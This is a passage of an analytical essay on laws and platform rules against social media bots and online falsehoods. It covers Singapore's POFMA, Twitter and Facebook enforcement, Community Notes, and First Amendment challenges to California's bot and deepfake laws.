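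The government had prepared for the Act with a parliamentary committee on deliberate online falsehoods, which reported in September 2018. K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said the Act targeted falsehoods, bots, trolls and fake accounts and would not apply to opinion or criticism. The government expected to deal with most falsehoods by ordering a correction to appear beside the original post, and to prosecute only people who lied deliberately.

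Critics concentrated on the correction orders. Any minister can order one after deciding that a statement is false and that an order is in the public interest, and the recipient can go to court only afterwards. The nine Workers' Party members who voted against the Act objected to ministers making the first decision, and human rights groups expected ministers to use this power against critics of the government. The Asia Internet Coalition, a trade group whose members included Facebook, Google and Twitter, called the law the most far-reaching of its kind. The objection to ministers deciding what is false applies less to section 8, because a judge would decide that in a criminal trial.

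Since then ministers have issued dozens of correction orders, the first in November 2019 over a Facebook post by an opposition politician, Brad Bowyer. No prosecution under section 8 seems to have been reported. One likely reason is that section 7 already covers bots that have spread a harmful falsehood, and carries up to ten years in prison, compared with six under section 8. Section 8 mainly adds bots that have not yet posted and lies that do no harm, and prosecutors have little reason to look for either. In July 2024 the government ordered platforms to block a network of 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. It used a separate law against foreign interference, which did not require it to show that any post was false.

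### What the platforms banned

Platforms could remove bots without a statute. Even the House version of Feinstein's bill, which would have made them enforce disclosure, specified that it did not require platforms to permit bots.

On 21 February 2018 Twitter announced new limits on automation, aimed at the basic technique of amplification, and gave developers until 23 March to comply. Software could no longer post identical or substantially similar messages from several accounts, whether simultaneously or on a schedule, or make several accounts like, retweet or follow the same thing together. Twitter made an exception for bulletins such as weather warnings and emergency alerts. Someone with several accounts could still post from one and retweet that post from a few of the others.

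Twitter also challenged accounts that its systems flagged as suspicious, for instance by asking the holder to confirm a phone number or solve a puzzle that is difficult for software. It reported challenging 9.9 million accounts a week in May 2018, up from 3.2 million a week the previous September. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had suspended more than 70 million accounts in May and June.

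Challenging a suspected bot is far milder than deleting it. A person wrongly flagged can pass the challenge in a minute, so Twitter could use a detector that made many mistakes. The challenge was no use for counting bots, though, because a person who had abandoned an account would fail it and an operator who paid workers to answer the puzzles would pass.

Facebook had fewer bots and more false identities. Its main rule was against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for groups of accounts or pages, automated or not, that work together to mislead others about who is behind them. In April 2018 the company removed more than 270 accounts and pages that the Internet Research Agency controlled, and said it did so solely because of who controlled them. In July it removed 32 more, whose operators it could not identify. One of these pages had created an event for a protest in Washington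 against a white nationalist rally, and genuine activist groups had joined as hosts. The protest's cause broke no rule, but Facebook removed the event because the account that started it was fake. That October it removed 559 pages and 251 accounts that posted American political material, many of them run by people in the United States who used fake accounts to drive traffic to websites full of advertisements.

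Both companies judged accounts mostly by their behavior rather than by whether their posts were true. They had the evidence to do this, since a platform can see what outsiders can't, such as that 40 accounts share a phone number or that a post arrived through its programming interface. They could also apply rules about behavior to millions of accounts in any language without interpreting the posts. These rules kept them out of unwanted political arguments as well. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote after the 2016 election that the company should be very cautious about becoming an arbiter of truth, and Twitter's head of public policy wrote in 2017 that his company should not be one. Much of the material that had caused the alarm, such as the Agency's devotional posts, also could not be called false.

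Conduct rules led to mistakes too. Twitter had already removed ImpostorBuster, the bot that fought antisemitism, under technical limits that applied equally to a bot spreading antisemitism at the same speed. Outsiders also had to trust the companies. Facebook published a handful of sample posts with each removal, too few for a researcher to check whether the accounts had been coordinated or how many ordinary users the company had removed by mistake.

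### The case for banning bots that post falsehoods

A ban limited to bots that post verifiably false statements looks attractive beside all of these. It would leave weather bots and parody accounts alone, and nobody would have to judge an opinion. The case for it depends on four premises:

- Somebody can identify which accounts are bots.
- Somebody can establish that a statement is false.
- A falsehood that software posts deserves none of the protection that the law gives to human speech.
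- Removing the accounts would reduce harm.

The argument for removing disinformation bots assumes that bots can be identified, that falsity can be established, and that automation removes the protection most democracies give to most political lies. If all of this holds, removal does some good and loses nothing of value. Without a way to identify bots, the rule becomes a ban on lying in general, which is roughly what section 7 of Singapore's Act is for harmful lies. Without a way to establish falsity, it becomes a ban on automation or on hidden automation, such as McNamee's. Automation might remove the protection because of its scale or because it creates a false impression that many people agree, but both reasons also apply to a bot network that spreads accurate statements.

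The premises also affect one another. The detector that examined 1,000 accounts found 80 of the 100 bots and wrongly flagged 90 people. If, to use invented numbers, a quarter of the flagged bots and a tenth of the flagged people had posted something verifiably false, a ban that required both a flag and a falsehood would remove 20 bots and 9 people. People would then make up 31 percent of the accounts removed, instead of 53 percent. But those 9 people would lose their accounts for doing something that is legal for a person, and the share would stay at 53 percent if flagged bots and flagged people were equally likely to have posted falsehoods.

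Bot identification has to be more reliable when the consequences are more serious. A detector accurate enough to trigger one of Twitter's challenges may be far too inaccurate to justify deleting an account, and a criminal conviction requires even better evidence.

The four premises also don't specify how many false posts would justify a ban. A bot that tweets every new article from a newspaper will sooner or later tweet one that is wrong, so a ban after one false post would eventually remove almost every automated news feed. If the ban applied only when the operator meant to deceive, enforcers would have to find the operator and prove a state of mind, as in California and Singapore. A middle course would be to ban accounts that keep posting a claim after someone has shown it to be false, but the results would depend on who had shown it and how quickly.

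The premise about harm can fail even when the others hold, because removing a bot achieves little if its operator can quickly register another or if people would have seen the same story elsewhere. The best evidence that removal would work is the Indiana simulation of deleted accounts, which assumed neither would happen.

Even a workable ban of this kind would have missed most of the cases that made people want one, including the Agency's human trolls, the Catalan bots that shared headlines, and Druking's program, which posted no statements.

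## Can a rule depend on content being verifiably false?

A ban on bots that post falsehoods requires someone to decide which statements are false. Limiting the ban to "verifiably false" statements seems to make that decision manageable, because evidence can disprove a claim that a hospital is closing but not an opinion about immigration. Two official definitions from the period also covered misleading statements, and they differed on honest mistakes and jokes.

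### Two definitions

The European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018) defined disinformation to guide policy, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice used the same wording that September. Singapore's definition of a false statement, available on Singapore Statutes Online, has legal force as part of the 2019 Act.

| | European Commission | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the content | It is "verifiably false or misleading" | It is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context |
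| Fact or opinion | Leaves out clearly identified partisan news and commentary | Covers only what a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact |
| Motive | Economic gain, or intent to deceive the public | None |
| Harm | It "may cause public harm", for example to elections, health or security | None |
| Exceptions | Reporting errors, satire and parody | None |

The word "verifiably" appears only in the European text, and it is unclear whether it applies to "misleading" as well as "false". If it does, an enforcer would need evidence that readers drew a wrong conclusion, which is harder to get than evidence that a claim is untrue. The words "in part" make Singapore's definition much broader, since one wrong date is enough to make a long post partly false.

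The Commission's definition requires a motive of either economic gain or deception, so a website that invents cancer cures to earn advertising money fits it even if nobody can prove that its owner wanted to deceive anyone. An honest mistake falls outside the definition because the motive is missing and the text excludes reporting errors. The Code of Practice also excluded misleading advertising, as ten Thije (2019) noted in *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice*.

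Singapore's Act deals with motive and harm elsewhere, in its criminal offences and in the public-interest condition for correction orders.

### Six automated posts

The table compares the two definitions with a plain ban, a hypothetical law requiring platforms to remove any bot that posts a verifiably false statement.

| What the bot posts | Does the plain ban apply? | Does the European definition fit? | Does Singapore's definition fit? | Should a ban apply? |
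|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty earthquake alert | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A true statistic without its context | No | Only if the motive and harm are there | Probably | No |
| A share of a person's false claim | Only if sharing counts as stating | Unclear | Yes | Only if the accounts fake popular support |
| An insult | No | No | No | No |
| An unconfirmed report that proves wrong | Yes, once somebody disproves it | No | Yes | Only if the operator leaves it uncorrected |
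| Satire | Yes, read literally | No | Only if readers would take it as fact | No |

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times tweeted that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck Isla Vista, near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925. The report came from Quakebot, the newspaper's program for turning United States Geological Survey (USGS) alerts into stories. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017), researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the old earthquake's location, and software mistook their work for a current event. TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) reported that the newspaper deleted the tweet and explained the error.

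This post was easier to disprove than most, so the plain ban would remove the account, and Californians would lose a source of news about real earthquakes. A ban limited to accounts that keep a claim up after somebody has disproved it would not apply to the newspaper. Under Singapore's Act, a minister could have ordered a correction to protect "public tranquillity", but the newspaper had already published one.

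Singapore's courts have ruled on a disputed statistic, though one posted by people rather than bots. In 2019 the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, wrote of "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, and "retrenched" means laid off. The sentence did not specify the denominator. If it meant PMETs' share of all local workers who had lost their jobs, a Straits Times headline that March had reported the same rise. If it meant the share of local PMETs who had lost their jobs, government figures showed a fall between 2015 and 2018.

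The government ordered the party to post corrections. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021) recounts that the High Court judge adopted the meaning that the figures contradicted and upheld the orders. The Court of Appeal also upheld the orders on this sentence, but read it as saying that the number of laid-off PMETs was rising, which was also false. The Singapore Judiciary's summary of the case, *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* (the Act's initials), explains that a correction order can stand if an appreciable part of the audience would read the post in the false sense, whatever the author meant and even if other reasonable readings are true.

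That test puts many statistics at risk, because people often quote a percentage without its base. A note giving both the percentage and its base would have helped readers. Removing an account over such a sentence would punish loose wording. Bots that quote statistics in short posts would be especially likely to break the rule this way.

Political bots mostly repeated other people's posts, so a ban on false statements would miss almost every amplification network if sharing did not count as making a statement. Singapore's courts did count repeating a claim as making a statement. In January 2020 The Online Citizen, a news site, reported a Malaysian group's allegation that prison officers had orders to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. The article attributed the claim, said its source was unnamed and noted that the site had asked the ministry for comment. The site argued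 that its report was true because the group had made the allegation, but the courts rejected this and upheld the correction order.

Applied to bots, the same reasoning would cover both 500 fake accounts that share a lie and a newspaper's feed that accurately reports a politician's false claim. The European wording may cover too little. It is limited to information that someone "created, presented and disseminated" for gain or to deceive, so it may not apply to a bot network that spreads a stranger's sincere mistake. The 500 accounts are objectionable because they fake popular support, whether or not the claim is true.

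An insult is the easiest case because evidence cannot disprove it, as when a bot calls a senator a clown. "Took bribes" would be a factual claim, and "traitor" could be either, depending on the context. A thousand bots insulting one person can still drive that person off a platform, but a rule against harassment can deal with them without anyone deciding what is true.

Unconfirmed reports are difficult for such a rule because they may be disproved only later. Suppose a bot that relays emergency radio traffic posts at two o'clock that a second gunman is at large, and the police rule this out at five. At three o'clock, nobody could have called the post verifiably false. A ban that applied at five would punish the operator for a falsehood nobody knew about when the bot posted it, and most of the post's eventual readers would already have seen it. Adding words such as "witnesses report" might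 not help in Singapore, where the High Court held in The Online Citizen's case that hearsay can be a statement of fact before anyone has verified it.

Officials also sometimes deny an early report that turns out to be right. Community Notes, which lets users on X attach corrections to posts, does little for such reports. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that users can write notes confirming that a post is not misleading, but that X does not let those notes reach the "Helpful" status required for display.

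A bot that posts invented headlines as a joke makes statements that are literally false. The Commission excluded satire outright. Singapore's Act protects it only if a reasonable person would not take it as fact, and a joke headline is easier to misread in a screenshot that omits the account's name. A note can explain the joke to people who missed it, while a ban can only remove the account. X's form for note writers, reproduced in *Request a Note* (2025), lists satire that readers might take as fact among the reasons for adding a note. It has separate entries for factual errors, missing context and unverified claims presented as fact, so the writer can choose the reason that fits.

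### What a falsity test misses

A plain ban on verifiably false content would cover a false earthquake alert, a mistaken report and satire, even when their operators had not tried to deceive anyone. It would not cover insults or selective statistics, which are closer to what had alarmed legislators. It would also have allowed most of the Internet Research Agency's posts.

Adding "or misleading" to the rule covers more of this material, but someone must then decide which context a post should have included. For example, a bot might post only real videos of police shootings. One reader will call the feed misleading because it omits how rare such shootings are, and another will say the videos show what official statistics hide. Evidence can show how many shootings there were, but not how many videos a fair account would post.

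Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, met the same limit when it used professional fact-checkers. The programme exempted opinion, speech by politicians and posts with no verifiable claim, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation. These exemptions kept fact-checkers out of arguments that evidence could not settle, but they also covered politicians' plain falsehoods.

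### Who should decide?

Ministers sometimes have the information needed to check a claim. Singapore's manpower ministry had the layoff figures, and its prison service knew how it carried out executions. Ministers can also set short deadlines, and The Online Citizen and the Singapore Democratic Party each had about a day to comply. But the orders came six days after The Online Citizen's article and 12 and 14 days after the party's two Facebook posts.

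The larger objection is that the government was judging its own critics. The Act lets a court set an order aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. A recipient therefore cannot win by showing that the falsehood was trivial. The order also stays in force during the appeal. One High Court judge put the burden of proof on the minister, partly because the government holds most of the relevant information, but two weeks later another judge put it on the speaker. The Court of Appeal agreed with the second judge, but it requires the speaker to show only a reasonable suspicion that a ground for setting the order aside exists. The minister must then produce evidence.

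Courts hear both sides and are independent of the minister, but they are slow. The Singapore Democratic Party received its orders on 14 December 2019 and lost in the High Court 53 days later, on 5 February 2020. On 8 October 2021, almost 22 months after the orders were issued, the Court of Appeal set aside part of one of them because readers would not have understood the post in the sense the minister had objected to.

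To speed up court rulings, a French law of December 2018 requires judges to rule within 48 hours on misleading claims spread online in the three months before a national election. The law covers only claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. France's Constitutional Council limited it further to obviously false claims, excluding opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. A judge can probably decide cases about obvious falsehoods in two days, but few of the posts that caused alarm would qualify.

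Professional fact-checkers are independent of the government, publish their reasoning and specialise in this work. They also agree with one another on clear cases. The six organisations used in Vosoughi and colleagues' study of true and false news agreed on 95 to 98 percent of classifications. But the political scientist Chloe Lim, who compared two American fact-checking outlets in 2018, found that they mostly agreed on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less often on statements in between. A ban on accounts would therefore be most consistent if it covered only content with the lowest rating.

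Fact-checking is also too slow to stop a fast-spreading rumour. Members of the Indiana team that studied bots and low-credibility articles found in 2016 that sharing of fact-checks typically lagged 10 to 20 hours behind sharing of the false stories. A bot network can finish spreading a story within an hour, so a verdict that arrives the next day can still justify removing the accounts but comes too late to contain the story.

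Users are the fourth possibility. On X, volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. An algorithm publishes a note if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful, so no official or company employee has to rule on the truth. The published notes seem accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and notes agreed with fact-checkers far more often than not. These results are not fully independent of professional fact-checking, because note writers often cite fact-checkers.

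The system's weakness is that most notes never appear, and those that do are often late. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 8.3 percent of the notes proposed on X up to January 2025 reached readers, with an average delay of 26 hours. Another analysis put the average at 65.7 hours. Delays may be shorter on some subjects. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 before a verdict on it, but 87.9 percent of the notes never got a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes on X have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has occurred. The think tank Demos, quoted in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, found that notes failed to mitigate the false claims behind the British riots of summer 2024.

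Requiring agreement across camps makes it hard for one side to control the notes, but it delays or blocks notes on the most divisive claims. Bot operators could also exploit the requirement by building up accounts with varied rating histories and having them vote together. For this reason, the Oversight Board advised Meta to leave countries with a record of large disinformation networks out of its initial expansion. Since July 2025, X has also let outside users run AI programs that write notes.

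### What the platforms do now

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Under the old programme, Meta could show a false post to fewer people and reject it as an advertisement. A note has no such consequences, and contributors can add one to opinions and to politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* says the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, so falsity alone is not enough for removal.

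Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that Meta's 1.4 million American contributors had produced about 0.036 published notes each in a year and a half. Meta replied to similar criticism by pointing out that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers had. But the two systems cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0 percent of them, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta said its programme was newer and needed time.

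The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote under Meta's new Community Notes system. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote and used a language model to sort them by subject. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Users asked to add helpful context do not limit themselves to verifiable claims, so they can respond to selective or inflammatory posts that a test for false content would miss, but they can also simply argue.

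In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards ending fact-checking there. The Oversight Board objected, arguing that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), a story from AFP, which is one of Meta's fact-checking partners. If Meta stops funding fact-checking organisations and they shrink, volunteers will have fewer sources to cite when they try to show that a post is false.

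## Would these rules have violated freedom of speech?

Even if officials could reliably tell true posts from false ones, they might have no power to act on the difference. In the United States, the First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same rule. Because the amendment limits governments and not companies, Twitter could delete millions of bots without raising a constitutional question, but a law ordering it to do so would have raised one. No court seems to have ruled on a law like California's SB 1001, so lawyers argued by analogy from cases about leaflets, licence plates and military medals.

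### Does a bot's output count as speech?

The First Amendment matters here only if courts treat a bot's posts as speech. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, found that most scholars who had written about this expected courts to do so. The Supreme Court had already protected speech on the internet in 1997 and violent video games in 2011. Speech does not have to be original to qualify, so a bot that only repeats other people's words could be covered. In a 1972 case about a foreign Marxist scholar who could not get a visa, the Court also recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, although it ruled against them. By the same logic, people who enjoy a bot's posts could object to a ban on it.

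Tim Wu, who later proposed the "Blade Runner" law, had taken the narrower view that the First Amendment covered tweets and blog posts but not purely functional output, such as a car alarm or a map. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a lawyer's column on the California bill, went further and argued that the Amendment protects an AI system's own speech, because the Amendment's text does not mention human beings. *I Smell a Bot*, the Houston Law Review comment on SB 1001, raised the harder case of a bot that sends a friend request, which may convey no particular message. An automated "like" probably does convey one, since a federal appeals court held in 2013 that a person who "liked" a candidate's Facebook page was speaking.

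It is harder to decide whether text counts as speech when no person chose the words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after talking to the company's chatbot for months. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling would have mattered little for most political bots of 2016 to 2019, which posted words that a person had written.

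### How much would the government have to prove?

The government can regulate even protected speech, but how much it must prove in court depends on what the law restricts. The standards judges apply are called levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its topic or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules about the time, place or manner of speech that hold whatever the speaker says. Under this standard, New York City could require performers in Central Park to use the city's sound system to limit noise.

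The Supreme Court has said that a ban on using sound trucks only for political speech is content-based, not merely a rule about manner, even if it treats every party alike. This counts against the campaign half of Dianne Feinstein's bill, which would have stopped candidates from using bots for campaign messages without banning other bots. The ban also covered openly labelled bots, so a court would have asked why a label was not enough.

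A labelling rule makes a bot's operator say something, which courts call compelled speech, though it does not stop anyone from posting. The Supreme Court has ruled that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. In 2018 it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres tell clients about abortion services. Governments have more freedom to require advertisers to state plain facts, and in 2010 the Court upheld a federal law that made sponsors of election advertisements identify themselves.

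| What the law does | What the government must show | Bot rule it might apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its topic or message | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | A ban on bots that post falsehoods |
| Regulates the manner of speech, whatever the content | A significant interest, narrow tailoring and other good ways to get the message across | A label on every bot |
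| Requires disclosure about election advertising | A substantial link to an important interest | A label on election bots, by analogy |
| Requires facts in advertising | A reasonable link to preventing deception | A label on sales bots |

SB 1001 fits awkwardly into this table. Hertzberg's first bot draft applied regardless of what a bot posted, so California could have defended it as a rule about manner. The enacted law covers only deception meant to produce a sale or influence a vote, so it depends on content. Lamo and Calo concluded that this ruled out the easier test, as did Weaver. *I Smell a Bot* argued that the law still regulates how people communicate, because a bot may express any view once its operator discloses that it is a bot. But the comment also noted that a bot discussing neither commerce nor politics need not be disclosed, the same distinction as in the sound truck example.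 The narrowing probably exposed the law to a harder test but gave it a much better chance of passing.

### The case against labelling every bot

Lamo and Calo analysed a hypothetical law requiring every automated account that interacts socially online to disclose that it is automated. They accepted that this was far from censorship, but doubted that a single purpose could justify it. Preventing fraud is a reason to label sales bots, and protecting elections is a reason to label bots that campaign, but neither is a reason to label a poetry bot. Legislators would need a separate justification for each kind of bot, including any invented later. Lamo and Calo gave the example of @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts ideas for magical realist stories and may or may not be automated. A label would end the uncertainty that is part of the work, and the artist would have no other way to create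 that uncertainty.

They also argued that a label would miss much of the harm. Labelled bots can still inflate a politician's follower count, push a topic into the trending list or fill a hashtag with junk. A user who sees the topic trending does not see the labels on the 500 profiles behind it. This is a good objection if only readers use the labels, but a weaker one if platforms leave labelled accounts out of their counts and rankings, which they could do automatically.

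Lamo and Calo considered this sorting dangerous in itself. Once every bot had a label, a platform could remove all of them to avoid disputes, and a foreign government could block the bots that criticised it without having to find them first. They admitted that American courts might not treat this as a First Amendment violation, since a company or a foreign state would be doing the blocking. Their two arguments are also in tension, because a label does little about amplification unless somebody uses it to filter accounts, and making accounts easier to filter also makes them easier to censor.

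Lamo and Calo's other concern was anonymity, which American courts protect strongly. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. In 1960 it struck down a ban on handbills that did not name the person responsible, and in 1995 it did the same to an Ohio law against unsigned campaign literature. A bot label doesn't name anyone, but a prosecutor enforcing a labelling rule has to find out who runs the account. Lamo and Calo imagined an eccentric Twitter user who keeps replying to a local politician's followers with the same criticism, and whom the politician reports as an undisclosed election bot. If the user turns out to have been posting by hand, they have broken no law but have lost their anonymity.

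Weaver thought the worry about anonymity irrelevant to political and commercial bots, because a programmer who wants to stay anonymous can post the same words by hand. This argument does not help a person wrongly accused of being a bot. Lamo and Calo suggested that a platform or trusted third party could certify that a user was human without revealing a name, though a prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate. In 2019 they noted that people could still prove they were human by holding a conversation, but expected this to become harder as bots improved. Language models have since made that test unreliable.

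Courts have faced similar conflicts in defamation suits. Under a widely used New Jersey standard, a plaintiff who wants to identify an anonymous critic must notify the critic, specify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm to both sides. A bot law could have required the same steps, but Lamo and Calo found no proposal that dealt with the problem. Without such steps, an accused user might have little protection. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California let a grand jury demand the identities of people who had anonymously reviewed an employer on the website Glassdoor.

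### Loose definitions and false complaints

Jamie Williams, who had written the Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter against the California bill, was more concerned with how legislators drafted these laws. In an August 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, she pointed out that Feinstein's bill did not require the Federal Trade Commission to define bots narrowly enough to exclude simple tools. A definition based only on automation could cover the voice-to-text software that some disabled people use to post.

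Williams argued that even a label would hurt such users. A label is meant to make readers discount a post, and because many platforms ban bots, a labelled user could also lose the account. She raised the same concern about research, art and parody. One Twitter bot posted short biographies drawn from American census data, and another generated mock apologies in the name of the actress Lena Dunham. Neither bot causes the harms that legislators described.

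Williams also repeated her objection to laws that force platforms to act on complaints, adding that censors, including a president of Ecuador, have exploited the copyright system. Complaints about bots would be especially poor evidence, because users cannot see the signals that platforms rely on. She did not object to platforms accepting reports voluntarily.

Better drafting can answer much of her argument about definitions. A person who dictates a post has composed it, so SB 1001's definition of a bot doesn't cover dictation. The problem with complaints is harder to fix because it comes from asking companies to make quick decisions on weak evidence. Weaver still thought California was wrong to drop the platforms' duties, since platforms were best placed to remove bots and the state had few resources for enforcement. He proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 or 120 hours and suspending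 accounts instead of removing them, so that real people could get theirs back. But a suspension in the last week of a campaign would silence a voter just as deletion would, and appealing could mean giving up anonymity.

A state that adopted Weaver's plan would probably also face a challenge under Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, struck down AB 2655, a California law that would have made platforms remove election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that users reported. He based the ruling on Section 230 rather than the First Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). California appealed, and the two sides filed their briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's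 *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for one of the challengers. Congress could avoid this problem by amending the statute, which a state cannot do.

### Would SB 1001 have survived?

Williams thought that SB 1001 "may be a good template" for other states. It targeted bots used to influence sales or votes, did not restrict artists and contained no complaint system. She noted that it was unclear whether the law required only an intent to mislead about the account's identity or also an intent to deceive about the content. She thought it would do little about foreign operators but might persuade businesses and campaigns to be open about their bots.

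Weaver and *I Smell a Bot* reached similar conclusions by comparing the law to disclosure rules for election advertising. Weaver noted that those rules do not stop anyone from speaking. *I Smell a Bot* added that labeling a bot is less intrusive than requiring campaign donors to reveal their names. It predicted that a court would apply a standard less demanding than strict scrutiny and uphold the law, though an operator might still show that it was unconstitutional as applied to a particular bot.

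The comparison with advertising is good but incomplete. The Supreme Court accepted sponsor disclosure because it tells voters who is trying to influence them, but a label such as "automated account" tells them only that a program is posting. A closer precedent is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). The Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had reached charities, but added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A label saying that an account is automated is much like that disclosure, since it states one fact about the speaker without judging the message.

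The Houston comment is less convincing when it suggests that automated speech, like defamation or obscenity, contributes too little to public debate to deserve constitutional protection. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to add depictions of animal cruelty to the short list of unprotected categories, and said that legislatures had no "freewheeling authority" to declare new ones. The comment also proposed dropping the law's election provision and extending its commercial one to bots that profit from web traffic. This would make the law easier to defend in court and cover sites that invent political stories for advertising money. But it would no longer cover the campaign worker in Fresno whose 200 accounts lie about a hospital, because the worker earns nothing from the clicks.

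SB 1001's commercial provision would very likely survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have long allowed rules against deceiving customers. The election provision is less certain to survive because it applies to political speech. A court that applied strict scrutiny would want evidence that undisclosed bots harm voters and that labels help. The evidence of harm is thin, and legislators had almost no evidence that labels help.

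### Why a ban on false posts is harder to defend

A ban on bots that post falsehoods restricts speech because of its content, so it would normally face strict scrutiny. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected one possible defence of such a ban, that false statements have no constitutional value. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act. Six of the nine justices found the Act unconstitutional. Falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of the ruling, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

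The six justices disagreed about the test. Anthony Kennedy and three others applied one close to strict scrutiny and thought the government could expose impostors by publishing a list of genuine medal holders. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied intermediate scrutiny and wanted a law tied more closely to specific harm. Congress then passed a narrower law. It punishes fraudulent claims about military service made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*.

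Under either test, a ban on every bot that posts a verifiably false statement would probably fail, because it would cover harmless lies and honest mistakes. Requiring intent would not be enough, since Alvarez won even though he knew he was lying. Singapore's offence of making a bot to spread a falsehood would have the same weakness in an American court, because it does not require likely harm.

Supporters could also argue that the ban targets automation, which is a way of delivering speech, not its content. But the ban would still depend on content, just as a ban on using sound trucks to tell lies would depend on what the trucks broadcast. Removing a whole account would also suppress future posts that might be true. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that a judge had used to shut down a newspaper for printing scandalous attacks on officials.

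Mendez's ruling on another California law, AB 2839, is the closest recent test. The law let any recipient sue over deceptive digital media that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said, if the material was likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. Satirists could post such material only with a label. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Mendez, of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, accepted in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in dealing with them. He cited phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary.

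California lost because it had to prove that milder measures would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would. He pointed to existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright, to public education, and to Community Notes on X. The state's expert had testified that false material spreads too fast for governments to counter. The record of Community Notes supports that worry, since most proposed notes never reach readers and the rest often arrive late.

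Mendez struck down AB 2839's labelling rule for satire along with the rest of the law, which he found "both censors and compels speech", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). A rule requiring labels on parody bots could face the same objection, but AB 2839 had defects that SB 1001 avoids. AB 2839 punished material that hurt a candidate and ignored equally deceptive material that helped one. It also let almost anybody sue, which invites malicious lawsuits. Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague, according to the summary in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

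A labelling rule also weakens the case for a ban, because the state would have to explain why it did not use the milder measure. Dishonest operators would ignore a ban as well as a labelling rule, and enforcing either one requires finding them. A ban would mainly help against operators who label their bots honestly but still lie. Even then, the labels would at least tell readers that, for example, 200 neighbours worried about a hospital were not real people.

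Narrower bans are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. Mendez suggested that California could target lies about the time, place or manner of voting, false speech that actually intimidates voters, or false statements about candidates, if the injured candidates sue. A rule against bots that tell people to vote on the wrong day would fit this advice, but it would cover very little of the material that had alarmed legislators.

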